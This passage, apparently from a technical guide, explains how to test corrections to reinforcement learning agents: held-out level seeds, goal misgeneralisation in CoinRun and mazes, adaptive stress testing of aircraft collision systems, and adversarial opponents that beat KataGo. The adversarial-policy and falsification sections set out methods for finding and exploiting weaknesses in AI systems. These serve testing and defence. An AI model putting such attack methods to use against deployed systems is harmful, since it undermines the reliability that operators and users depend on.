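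Two ranges are enough to test a training method, but a correction needs four:

| Seeds | Use |
|---|---|
| 0–999 | Training the original agent |
| 1,000–1,999 | Finding failures and designing the correction |
| 2,000–2,999 | Choosing between versions of the correction |
| 3,000 onwards | Final test |

Developers need a separate range of levels for choosing between versions, because the version that scores best may just have been lucky on those levels. Suppose they try 20 versions on 200 levels, and each version would succeed on 95% of all possible levels. If the versions fail independently, the best one will score 97.6% on average. On new levels, that version would average 95%.

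Developers who adjust the correction after seeing the final results have used those levels for design, so they need new seeds for the next test. New seeds are easy to generate, but developers can still gradually fit their methods to the generator itself. *Building2Building* (2026), which proposes a new benchmark, repeats an earlier warning that years of testing on the same benchmarks may produce this kind of overfitting.

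### Why levels from training are not enough

The researchers who blinded an agent to hazards in CoinRun also trained agents on different numbers of levels. They tested each agent on 10,000 random draws from its training levels and 10,000 from new ones. The table shows the first of two runs.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Difference (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
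| 100 | 99.96% | 61.81% | 38.15 |
| 300 | 99.82% | 66.95% | 32.87 |
| 1,000 | 99.67% | 74.93% | 24.74 |
| 3,000 | 99.65% | 89.87% | 9.78 |
| 10,000 | 99.47% | 97.53% | 1.94 |
| 30,000 | 99.55% | 98.66% | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 99.57% | 99.25% | 0.32 |

The agent with the best score on its training levels performed worst on new ones. It seems to have memorised how long each level takes, using irrelevant background objects as cues. The second run gave similar results, with success on new levels rising from 64.13% to 99.35%.

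Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern across Procgen, where agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels. In most games, these agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

All these agents learned from scratch, so the percentages don't carry over to corrections. But developers may base a correction on a few dozen failing levels, even if the original agent trained on 100,000. The original training probably offers some protection, but the correction can still depend on a detail those levels happen to share.

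### Measuring the change on held-out levels

Let S_train and S_held be an agent's success rates on training levels and held-out levels. The measure is the correction's effect on held-out levels minus its effect on training levels:

$$H=\big[S_{\text{held}}(\pi')-S_{\text{held}}(\pi)\big]-\big[S_{\text{train}}(\pi')-S_{\text{train}}(\pi)\big].$$

Suppose the original platform agent trained on 1,000 levels. Its developers pick 20 lava-free levels from the design range where it jumps too late. They fine-tune the agent on these 20 levels, mixing in the old training levels to prevent forgetting.

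| Levels | Original agent | Corrected agent | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 failing levels | 0 | 18 | +18 levels |
| 1,000 training levels | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) | 0 points |
| 5,000 held-out levels | 4,500 (90%) | 4,250 (85%) | −5 points |

The correction works on the levels it was meant for and leaves success on the training levels unchanged, but H, the change in success on held-out levels, is −5 points. The agent now jumps early at lava too, except on the training levels, where it had learned when to jump at each pool. If the correction fixed 150 held-out levels and broke 400, the standard error of H is about 0.5 points, so noise can't explain the loss.

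H measures overfitting rather than damage. If a correction raises success by 4 points on training levels and 1 point on held-out levels, H is −3 even though the agent improved on both. If success falls by 5 points on both, H is zero despite the damage. Testers should therefore judge damage by the held-out change and report it alongside H.

As with any control, held-out levels can be used to detect a loss of skill only if the original agent has some skill on them. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked this by comparing trained agents with one that acts at random. In Heist, a Procgen maze game, agents trained for 8 million steps earned an average of 4.42 points on training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels. Agents trained for 25 million steps earned 6.94 and 3.00, so almost all of the improvement was on training levels. The longer runs also used more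 parallel copies of the game, which may have contributed. The random agent earned 3.15 on the held-out levels, so a correction that destroyed everything the trained agents had learned might hardly change their held-out score.

How the agent chooses its actions can matter more than the correction. Keshari tested the same trained networks in two ways on Miner, another Procgen game. On held-out levels, the agents earned 5.93 points when they sampled actions from their probabilities, but 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, which was less than the random agent's 1.17. Testers should have the original and corrected agents choose actions the same way the deployed agent will.

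Researchers should also set the seeds explicitly, because Procgen otherwise draws different levels each time. When Keshari compared two network designs on three draws of Heist levels, the p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, although the networks hadn't changed. Finally, both scores should come from finished agents. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier projects and found that six report test scores averaged over several versions of an agent that was still learning.

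### Breaking the result down by generator settings

A five-point loss could be a small decline everywhere or a collapse on one kind of level. In the example, testers could sort the 5,000 held-out levels by the number of lava pools:

| Lava pools | Levels | Original agent | Corrected agent | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3,500 | 92% | 93% | +1 |
| One or two | 1,000 | 88% | 79% | −9 |
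| Three or more | 500 | 80% | 41% | −39 |

Long levels tend to contain more lava pools, so length could be the cause even when lava seems to be. To separate the two, testers can generate short and long levels with the same number of pools, then vary the number of pools at a fixed length. They can also change only the layout, for example by moving a pool from flat ground to the bottom of a slope.

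This requires a generator with adjustable settings. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) criticises Procgen and similar benchmarks because their variation is hard to control, and uses CARL, which exposes each feature of the environment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MiniHack, in which researchers describe levels in NetHack's own language. With a less flexible generator, testers can still count the hazards in each finished level and sort the results, although rare combinations may take many seeds to find.

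*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests four-legged robots on terrain generated from eight settings, including slope, stair height and gap width. To find the limit of a skill, the benchmark increases one setting, with all other features flattened, until the robot succeeds only half the time. One robot's limit for climbing stairs was 4 cm with one training method and 5 cm with several others, while with nearly all methods it could handle the steepest downhill slopes. Running this test before and after a correction would show which skill got worse and by how much.

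As with broken episodes, testers should rerun the levels where an agent did worst. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 2,000 levels. After four episodes per level, it would appear, by chance, to succeed only 19% of the time on its worst quarter of levels.

### Going beyond the training range

New seeds give new examples of familiar levels, but a deployed agent may encounter kinds of levels that were not in its training. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore also tested their robots on structured courses, such as staircases and trenches, that were not used in training with any method. On the Go1 robot, two training methods did almost equally well on random terrain, with success rates of 61.6% and 62.3%, but their success rates on the structured courses were 38.6% and 45.8%. On three of the five robots, the method that did best on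 random terrain was not the best on the courses.

Testers can also push a single setting past its training range. If the training levels had at most three lava pools, the test might include levels with four to six. Agents can sometimes handle such changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a CoinRun agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level also collected them elsewhere. A correction could destroy an ability like this without changing how the agent performs on levels within the training range.

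If the generator's settings make the levels too hard, the test is uninformative. The generator may produce gaps wider than the agent can jump, or the original agent may already fail almost everywhere. At full difficulty, none of the methods that Gilewicz and colleagues tested solved more than 5% of the random levels on three of the robots, so they ran their main comparison on terrain at a quarter of that difficulty.

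### Features that always occur together

Testing on held-out levels, no matter how many, cannot reveal a fault if the generator never produces the situation that exposes it. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs to the end and an agent that looks for the coin both succeed, whatever the seed.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They also tested the original agent from the CoinRun blindness experiment, and it too ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident.

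The maze agent described earlier has a similar fault. It sometimes heads for the corner where the cheese used to be. Langosco and colleagues found that varying the cheese's position near that corner during training didn't prevent this until the area where it could appear was quite large.

A correction can also teach an agent the wrong cue. Suppose the correction is meant to make the agent jump early at wide gaps, but the generator gives every wide gap a dark background and every narrow gap a light one. After fine-tuning, the agent may jump early because the gap is wide or because the background is dark. Its success rate on levels from this generator would be the same either way, so testers have to change the generator to produce wide gaps with light backgrounds and narrow gaps with dark ones. If the agent then jumps early at the narrow gaps, it has learned to respond to the background instead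 of the width.

Testers need to guess which features the agent might have confused. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used a language model to list what could go wrong for a maze agent trained to find cheese. The list included a habit of going to a fixed location and confusion when the maze contains fake cheese. A list like this is an easy starting point, but it may omit the feature that matters.

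Sometimes the developers also have to decide what the agent should have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, but the training reward doesn't determine whether the agent should follow colour or shape. If a correction leaves a similar choice open, levels from a changed generator will show which cue the agent follows. Developers can judge whether that cue is wrong only if they have written down what the correction was meant to cover.

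A generator may also produce levels that reveal the fault too rarely. If they make up 1% of held-out levels, an agent that fails on all of them loses only one percentage point from its overall success rate. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training on rare examples may not remove the fault either. In one maze game, agents trained on randomly sampled levels did not learn to seek the cheese unless it was away from the corner in about 10% of those levels. In another, where the agent could confuse the cheese with a dish, it was enough for revealing levels to make up about 1% of the training levels.

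To see where their agents failed, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of one maze with the same walls and starting point, but put the cheese in a different place in each. Testers can use the same design to test a correction by changing one feature of a level at a time and running the original and corrected agents on every copy.

### Automatic level design and the missing experiment

Procgen is still in use. For example, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains on 200 levels per game and tests on later levels. Recent work also uses other tests, such as the robot terrains. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) tests on a mixture of human-designed and randomly generated tasks of varying complexity.

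Much of this work is about unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses training levels to suit the agent's current abilities. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes two common criteria, regret and learnability. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so programs have to estimate it. Learnability favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. The usual score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and it is highest when p is 50%.

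Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen methods, and none was among the best on every robot and test. A simple rule that raises the difficulty after success and lowers it after failure was in the leading group most often, in 13 of 20 comparisons, while sampling levels uniformly at full difficulty was never in that group.

These methods choose levels for training, but testers could use the same criteria to choose test levels for a corrected agent. Levels that the original agent solves about half the time would be sensitive to a small general decline. They would be poorly suited to detecting a sudden failure at something the agent used to do reliably, so the test also needs levels that the original agent nearly always solves.

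Selecting levels with high regret can expose rare faults. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, programs that did this usually showed the agent more of the levels that reveal such faults than random sampling did. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, all of these methods taught the agent to seek the cheese when only 1% of the generator's levels had it elsewhere. If the generator never produced such levels, the methods helped only when the program could create them by editing levels. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one method did worse than random sampling because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

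No published study seems to have measured how much an edited or repaired reinforcement learning agent changes on held-out levels compared with its training levels. The CoinRun blindness edits come close, but the researchers didn't separate training levels from new ones when they tested the edited agents. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level kept learning, without reward, on levels where the coin could be elsewhere. This tested a repair with a changed generator, but the agent had already practised on the changed levels. A more direct experiment would apply the same correction to two CoinRun agents, one trained on 100 levels and one on 100,000, and compare their H.

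## Searching for situations the correction broke

Even thousands of randomly generated held-out levels may not include the few situations in which a correction does damage. Testers can instead use falsification, a directed search for cases in which a system fails. To check a correction, they need to narrow that search to situations where the corrected agent fails and the original agent doesn't.

Random testing can take a very long time to find a situation that the correction broke. Suppose a corrected agent in a platform game lands in lava only if an enemy turns left at each of 20 moments, with even odds each time, and the original agent survives the same turns. The corrected agent would fail this way in about one episode in a million, so testers would need about three million random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

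A search can be much faster if it measures how close the agent came to the lava. If every left turn brings the agent a little closer, the search can keep that turn and work on the next one, so about 40 episodes are enough on average. But if the distance doesn't change until the agent has made all 20 left turns, the search does no better than random testing.

Falsification is a search designed to make failures more common, so the share of its episodes that fail doesn't measure how often the agent fails outside the search.

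### A second learner that looks for failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent under test stays fixed while a second learner chooses the disturbances, which are the random events around the agent, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. The search repeats these steps:

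1. The simulator returns to a fixed starting state.
2. The second learner chooses a disturbance.
3. The agent under test responds as usual, and the simulator moves forward one step.
4. The second learner keeps choosing disturbances until the agent fails or time runs out.
5. The second learner uses the rewards it received to make better choices in the next episode.

Its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure}\\ \log p(x|s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

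R_E is a fixed reward for causing a failure. The miss distance d measures how close the agent came to failing, so the second learner can improve before it has found any failure. The last term depends on how likely the disturbance x was in state s. Without it, the search would return failures that hardly ever happen. For example, an oncoming car can almost always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment.

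The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's likelihood, so once the prize is large enough, the highest-scoring path is the most likely path to a failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that this path's likelihood is also an upper limit for every other path to failure. But the limit applies to each path separately, and many unlikely paths can still add up to a high failure rate. The limit also holds only if the search found the most likely path. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a less likely one, and that it needs accurate models of everything the agent might meet.

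One example tests a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart. The second learner pushes the cart at each step to find the most likely series of pushes that makes the network fail. The method needs no information about the network's internals, so testers can apply it to almost any trained agent that runs in a simulator.

Some simulators don't reveal their internal state or let testers set the disturbances directly. In that case, the second learner can choose a random seed for each step. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same path exactly. Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried. At each branching point, it usually follows the seed with the highest value of

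$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point and n is the number of times the search has chosen the seed there. The second part favours seeds that the search has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly. The search also adds new seeds from time to time. When it reaches the end of a known branch, it finishes the episode with random seeds and updates the averages along the branch.

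### Rewarding failure in one agent and safety in the other

To avoid wasted effort, Lee and colleagues propose differential adaptive stress testing, which searches the original and corrected agents at once. Searching for the corrected agent's failures and then replaying each one with the original agent is wasteful if the two agents share most of their faults, because nothing steers the search away from the old ones.

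To apply the method to a correction, testers run the corrected and original agents in separate copies of the simulator. Both copies start in the same state and receive the same new seed at each step, so the agents meet identical events as long as they act identically. Once their actions differ, the same seed can produce different events. But reseeding at every step prevents an extra random draw from shifting all the later ones, which is the problem described earlier for paired episodes.

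If d′ and d are the miss distances of the corrected and original agents, and ρ′ and ρ are the likelihoods of the events they meet at each step, the total reward is

$$\begin{aligned}G=\;&R_E\,\mathbf{1}[\pi'\text{ fails}]-d'\,\mathbf{1}[\pi'\text{ stays safe}]\\&-R_E\,\mathbf{1}[\pi\text{ fails}]+d\,\mathbf{1}[\pi\text{ stays safe}]\\&+\sum_t\big(\log\rho'_t+\log\rho_t\big).\end{aligned}$$

The first line rewards the second learner for making the corrected agent fail or come close to failing. The second line penalises the learner if the original agent fails and rewards it for keeping that agent well clear of failure. The last line favours likely events in both simulators.

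Suppose failure in the platform game means landing in lava, the miss distance is the number of tiles between the agent and the lava, and R_E is 100. The table shows the score before the likelihood terms.

| Outcome | Corrected agent's part | Original agent's part | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected agent lands in lava, original clears it by 3 tiles | 100 | 3 | 103 |
| Corrected agent clears it by 1 tile, original by 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
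| Both land in lava | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Corrected agent clears it by 3 tiles, original lands in lava | −3 | −100 | −103 |

The prize has to be large compared with the likelihood terms. If the path in the first row needs two events that each have a 1% chance, they subtract about 18 points across the two simulators. With a prize of 100, the path still scores about 85. With a prize of 10, it would score about −5, and the search would rank an ordinary episode in which both agents survive above it.

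If the agents choose their actions partly at random and the seeds also control those choices, the likelihood has to include the probability of each action. Otherwise, the search could make the corrected agent take an action it would choose once in a million times, and report this as a likely failure.

### Near-collisions in a safer aircraft system

Lee and colleagues used the differential search to compare two systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. TCAS was in use, and ACAS X was a prototype of its replacement. Neither is a trained agent, and ACAS X is a new design rather than a correction of TCAS. But as with a correction, the researchers wanted to know where ACAS X was worse, even though it was safer overall.

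A near-collision here means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X reduced the rate on three large sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000, ACAS X |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 |
| 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 |
| 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 |

The researchers then ran the search from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. They also ran the opposite search, looking for encounters where TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't.

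| | ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Near-collisions among them | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions that led to them | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues note that the search found 39% more near-collisions with TCAS, which agrees with the random tests. However, several paths can come from the same start, so the number of starts is a better comparison. If both systems were equally weak, the starts would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 22 about 5% of the time by chance. The counts also depend on how well the search worked in each direction, so they can't replace the rates from random encounters.

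In one case, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically at high speed. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before they could. ACAS X then issued stronger instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no instructions and the aircraft passed safely.

In another case, one aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. In a third, both aircraft turned towards each other, and ACAS X warned the pilots only nine seconds before the near-collision. TCAS prevented both near-collisions by warning the pilots earlier.

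ACAS X often warns pilots later because its designers wanted fewer unnecessary alerts. On one set of encounters, it cut the number of alerts from 252,656 to 121,267. Lee and colleagues found that the delay can cause extra near-collisions when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly. Testers look for unintended effects like this after a correction.

Lee and colleagues judged all 28 paths to be very rare in real flying. The search's own likelihoods for the three cases above range from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. These are probability densities, so they support only a rough ranking and don't measure how often the encounters would happen. In the third case, it isn't clear that aircraft could reach the starting position in normal flight.

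A directed search can also take a lot of computing. With 3,000 tries from each start, the search in each direction ran about 8.1 million pairs of simulations. Lee and colleagues didn't compare it with random testing that used the same amount of computing, but they did make that comparison in a test of ACAS X alone, using 100 starting positions. Tree search found more near-collisions when given more computing time, while random sampling found none in the same time.

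### Unavoidable failures, repeats and flukes

The most likely failure isn't always useful to know about. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) describe two common problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. The search finds failures the system couldn't have avoided, and it keeps finding the same kind of failure. They tested a simple program that drives two cars towards a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that the ordinary search returned, a pedestrian walked too close to a car that had already stopped.

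To find more variety, they gave the second learner a bonus for failures that differed from those it had already found. They divided the path of each car or pedestrian into n segments and took the average position c_i in each one. The difference between two paths is

$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|c_i^{(1)}-c_i^{(2)}\big\|.$$

With the bonus, the same number of search iterations returned a wider mix:

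| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

This is one small scenario, and testers would have to set the size of the bonus for each new environment. If the bonus is too large, the search may favour strange failures over likely ones.

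Corso and colleagues excluded unavoidable failures by using a formal set of driving rules that define how a car should respond to danger. They counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules in more than a chosen share of steps. The car was not at fault in the most common type of crash under the ordinary reward. Under the new reward, it broke the rules at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it broke them for more than a quarter of the steps.

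A differential search excludes many unavoidable failures, because it only keeps situations that the original agent survives. But once the agents' actions differ, a deadly enemy may move towards the corrected agent and none towards the original, even with the same seeds. Testers should therefore replay each failure and check that both agents faced comparable events. Computing random numbers from event labels, as in the epidemic simulations described earlier, would make this easier.

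A differential search can also find flukes. For any two agents that act differently, there is probably some series of events that one survives and the other doesn't, even if neither is worse overall. For comparison, it is useful to run the search in reverse, and to run it on the original agent and a harmlessly changed copy.

Testers can also check each case separately by replaying it until just before the agents' actions first differ, then running each agent 100 times from that point with random events occurring at their normal rates. If the corrected agent fails 30 times and the original fails twice, the correction has made this situation much more dangerous. If both fail twice, the failure found by the search was probably bad luck.

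### Searching for any difference between two versions

Testers can also look for large differences in behaviour without first defining a failure. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell did this in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), using three saved versions of a robot policy trained by reinforcement learning to cross a crowd. The versions had average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. Each later version is an earlier one with more training, so comparing them is close to comparing an original agent with a fine-tuned one.

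A second learner controlled the crowd, which moved the same way for both robots. At each step, this learner received a reward equal to the squared difference between the robots' actions, and at the end it received a multiple of the squared difference between their final states. The final states matter because two robots can move in opposite directions at every step and still end up in the same place.

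Du and colleagues used the search to make short videos that showed two versions in the same situation. People who watched these videos picked the better robot in 114 of 120 comparisons, while people who watched randomly generated examples did so in 65. The videos could help testers see what a correction changed. But the reward counts harmless differences as much as harmful ones and ignores how likely the crowd's movements are, so the search can't show whether a correction did damage.

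Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, search for differences in how well two versions of a system follow a rule. They tested a self-driving system before and after retraining on new data. It is often unclear exactly what a car should do in a given scene, so they used rules about how its behaviour should change when the scene changes. For example, if the weather changes from sunny to rainy, the car should slow down.

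Their method uses evolutionary search, which keeps a group of candidates, selects the best, and combines and alters them to make new ones. One group contains driving scenes and another contains changes to those scenes, such as adding rain or a pedestrian. If E′ and E measure how badly the retrained and original versions break the rule, the score for a scene and a change is

$$\big|\max(E',0)-\max(E,0)\big|.$$

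The score is lower when a scene is too different from every scene in a set of about 800 recorded during earlier simulated drives. To reduce noise, the researchers ran each promising case three times and used the median.

Each search could run up to 500 simulations of about two minutes each. Over ten runs, the cases found by the researchers' method scored 1.55 on average, compared with 1.01 for a standard evolutionary search and 1.11 for random search. The standard search did no better than random search on this measure, so a directed search isn't automatically worth using. When the researchers counted only cases that were very different from each other, the standard search sometimes found more than their method.

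The score is positive for improvements as well as damage. If the original version breaks the rule by 2 and the retrained version by 0.5, the score is 1.5, even though the retraining helped. Testers looking for collateral damage could remove the absolute value signs, so that only cases where the new version does worse get a positive score. Breaking a rule also doesn't always lead to a crash. For example, a car that doesn't slow down in rain may already be driving slowly enough.

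The researchers also fitted a simple model that describes the cases in readable rules. For example, a rule might link a large difference to driving faster than 70 km/h in fog. After a correction, testers could use such rules to turn a list of separate failures into a hazard to test in future.

### Go programs that lost to new opponents

A correction can pass every test based on old failures and still fail when someone searches for new ones. The best example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a specially trained opponent could reliably beat KataGo, even though that opponent lost to amateurs. KataGo's developer then added positions based on this weakness to the program's training.

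Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to beat the program and training the program to beat that opponent. In the other, they gave the program a different type of neural network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program, and the table shows how often these opponents won. With more visits, the program looks further ahead before each move.

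| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against opponents the programs had already met. A program trained on known positions never lost to the original opponent. During the nine rounds, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each latest opponent. But training the new opponent in the first row took only 6% of the computing used to train the program, and training the one in the third row took less than 5%.

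The defences did make some attacks harder. The opponent in the third row won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. These results are also from 2024, so newer programs may be harder to beat.

Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up more ordinary playing strength than KataGo's developer was. To preserve that strength, they still devoted 82% of the program's training during the nine rounds to ordinary games against itself. The new type of network was slower to train and played worse than the usual type when both used the same amount of computing per move. To measure how much ordinary strength a defence loses, testers need to play the original and defended programs against the same ordinary opponents, because win rates against special opponents don't show this.

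Most of the new opponents exploited variations of the original weakness, so they revealed incomplete corrections rather than collateral damage. The opponent in the first row exploited a different weakness. To find out whether the defence caused that weakness, testers would have to play the same opponent against the version of the program without the defence.

Testers should run a new search against the corrected agent instead of just replaying the failures that led to the correction. Starting from an earlier search can reduce computation, but it may lead back to the same kind of failure. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness by starting from an early version of the original opponent, because this encouraged more exploration.

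### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may have missed some, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Only a proof can rule out failures across a whole region of situations. The search also doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the earlier formula of 3/n applies to independent random episodes, and each episode in a search depends on the ones before it.

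The Go experiments show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. In three of the nine rounds, the new opponent did relatively poorly against the program it was training to beat, which made those versions of the program look more robust. But the opponent from the last round could beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

Readers can judge a search that found nothing the correction broke only if they know how hard the testers looked. The table shows what a report should include, using the aircraft study as an example.

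| What to report | Search for near-collisions with ACAS X but not TCAS |
|---|---|
| Starting situations | 2,700, drawn from a model based on radar data |
| Tries from each start | 3,000 |
| Longest episode | 50 steps |
| What the second learner controlled | How pilots flew when not following instructions |
| What it couldn't change | Sensors without noise, and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay |
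| Definition of failure | Within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically |
| Result | 28 near-collisions, from 10 starts |

The limits on the second learner matter as much as the number of tries. Since the aircraft search couldn't add sensor errors, it couldn't find a near-collision caused by one. Testers should also report the computing time and the closest miss, and run random testing for the same time as a comparison. A graph of failures found against time is also useful, because if the search was still finding new failures when it stopped, a longer search would probably have found more.

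Testers can check whether the search works by planting faults in copies of the corrected agent. For example, they could make 20 copies, each with a rule that makes it step into one particular kind of lava pool, and run the search on every copy with the same budget. If the search finds only 8 of the 20 faults, then finding none in the real agent is weak evidence that it has none. If it finds all 20, it probably misses no more than about 14% of faults of that kind, though it may miss other kinds.

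## Proving that whole regions of behaviour are preserved

Tests and searches check one episode at a time, so they can always miss a failure in an episode that testers didn't run. For some agents, testers can instead use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the agent meets a stated requirement from every starting state in a region. In the platform game, a region might contain every start between 3.0 and 3.1 tiles from a gap at a speed between 2.0 and 2.1, and the requirement might be that the agent clears the gap. A single proof would cover all of the infinitely many starting states in that region.

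### What a verifier can establish

Many verifiers use reachability analysis. They enclose the starting states in a box and work out every action the policy could choose inside it. They then use a model of the environment to compute a new box that contains every state that could follow, and repeat this for each step. If no box touches lava, no start in the region leads to lava.

The boxes are usually too big, because the exact set of reachable states is too complicated to compute. If each step widened the box by an extra 10%, it would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. When a box touches lava, the agent may be able to reach it, or the box may have grown too much.

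A verifier is sound if every region it approves is free of failures. It is incomplete if it sometimes can't approve a region from which the agent always succeeds. A pass from a sound but incomplete verifier proves there are no failures in the region, but a failure to pass is not evidence of damage. If a region passes before a correction but not afterwards, testers need to run episodes there to find out whether the behaviour broke.

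Even a pass depends on an accurate model of the environment and on a verifier without bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so results very close to a limit can depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

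### Repairing failures while protecting successes

Lu and colleagues used a verifier to protect working behaviour during a repair. Let S(π) be the set of starting states from which agent π succeeds. Their repair-with-preservation problem is to find a corrected agent π′ that solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\big|S(\pi')\setminus S(\pi)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi)\subseteq S(\pi').$$

The correction should repair as many failing starts as possible without making any successful start fail. The unchanged agent meets this condition, so a solution always exists, although that solution may repair nothing.

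Lu and colleagues divided the starting states into small regions and sampled 100 starts in each. A region is verified if it passes the verifier's check, failing if at least one sampled start fails, and unresolved otherwise. The method protects the verified regions and tries to repair the failing ones, but it ignores the unresolved ones.

They tested two small neural network controllers. One steers an underwater vehicle, which has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The robustness score measures how comfortably it does so. If y_t is the distance at time t, the score is

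$$\rho=\min_t\,\min(y_t-10,\;50-y_t).$$

A score of 2 means the vehicle never came within 2 metres of a limit, and a negative score means it crossed one. The other controller is for Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must get out of a valley in time. Its score is how far the car gets past the finish.

The repair uses simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to the network's weights. It keeps changes that improve an overall score and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. For weights θ, the overall score is

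$$E(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s\in \text{repair}}\rho(s,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{LK}\sum_{s\in\text{protected}}\log\rho(s,\theta),$$

where K is the number of samples per region, L is the number of protected regions and λ sets the strength of protection. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a margin approaches zero. Halving a margin costs the same whether it shrinks from 4 metres to 2 or from 4 centimetres to 2. Since one bad start could still disappear in the average, the method also rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail.

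These safeguards cover only samples, so Lu and colleagues ran the verifier again on every region after the repair. They didn't run it during the search because it is slow. For Mountain Car, it took 33 minutes per region on average, or about 490 processor-hours for all 900 regions.

| Controller | Verified regions | Unresolved | Failing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 |
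| Vehicle, protected repair | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Vehicle, unprotected repair | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
| Mountain Car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Mountain Car, protected repair | 469 | 21 | 410 |
| Mountain Car, unprotected repair | 485 | 52 | 363 |

The protected repair fixed 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and 23.5% for Mountain Car, and every previously verified region passed verification again. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the overall score instead of trying random changes, found no acceptable repair for either controller.

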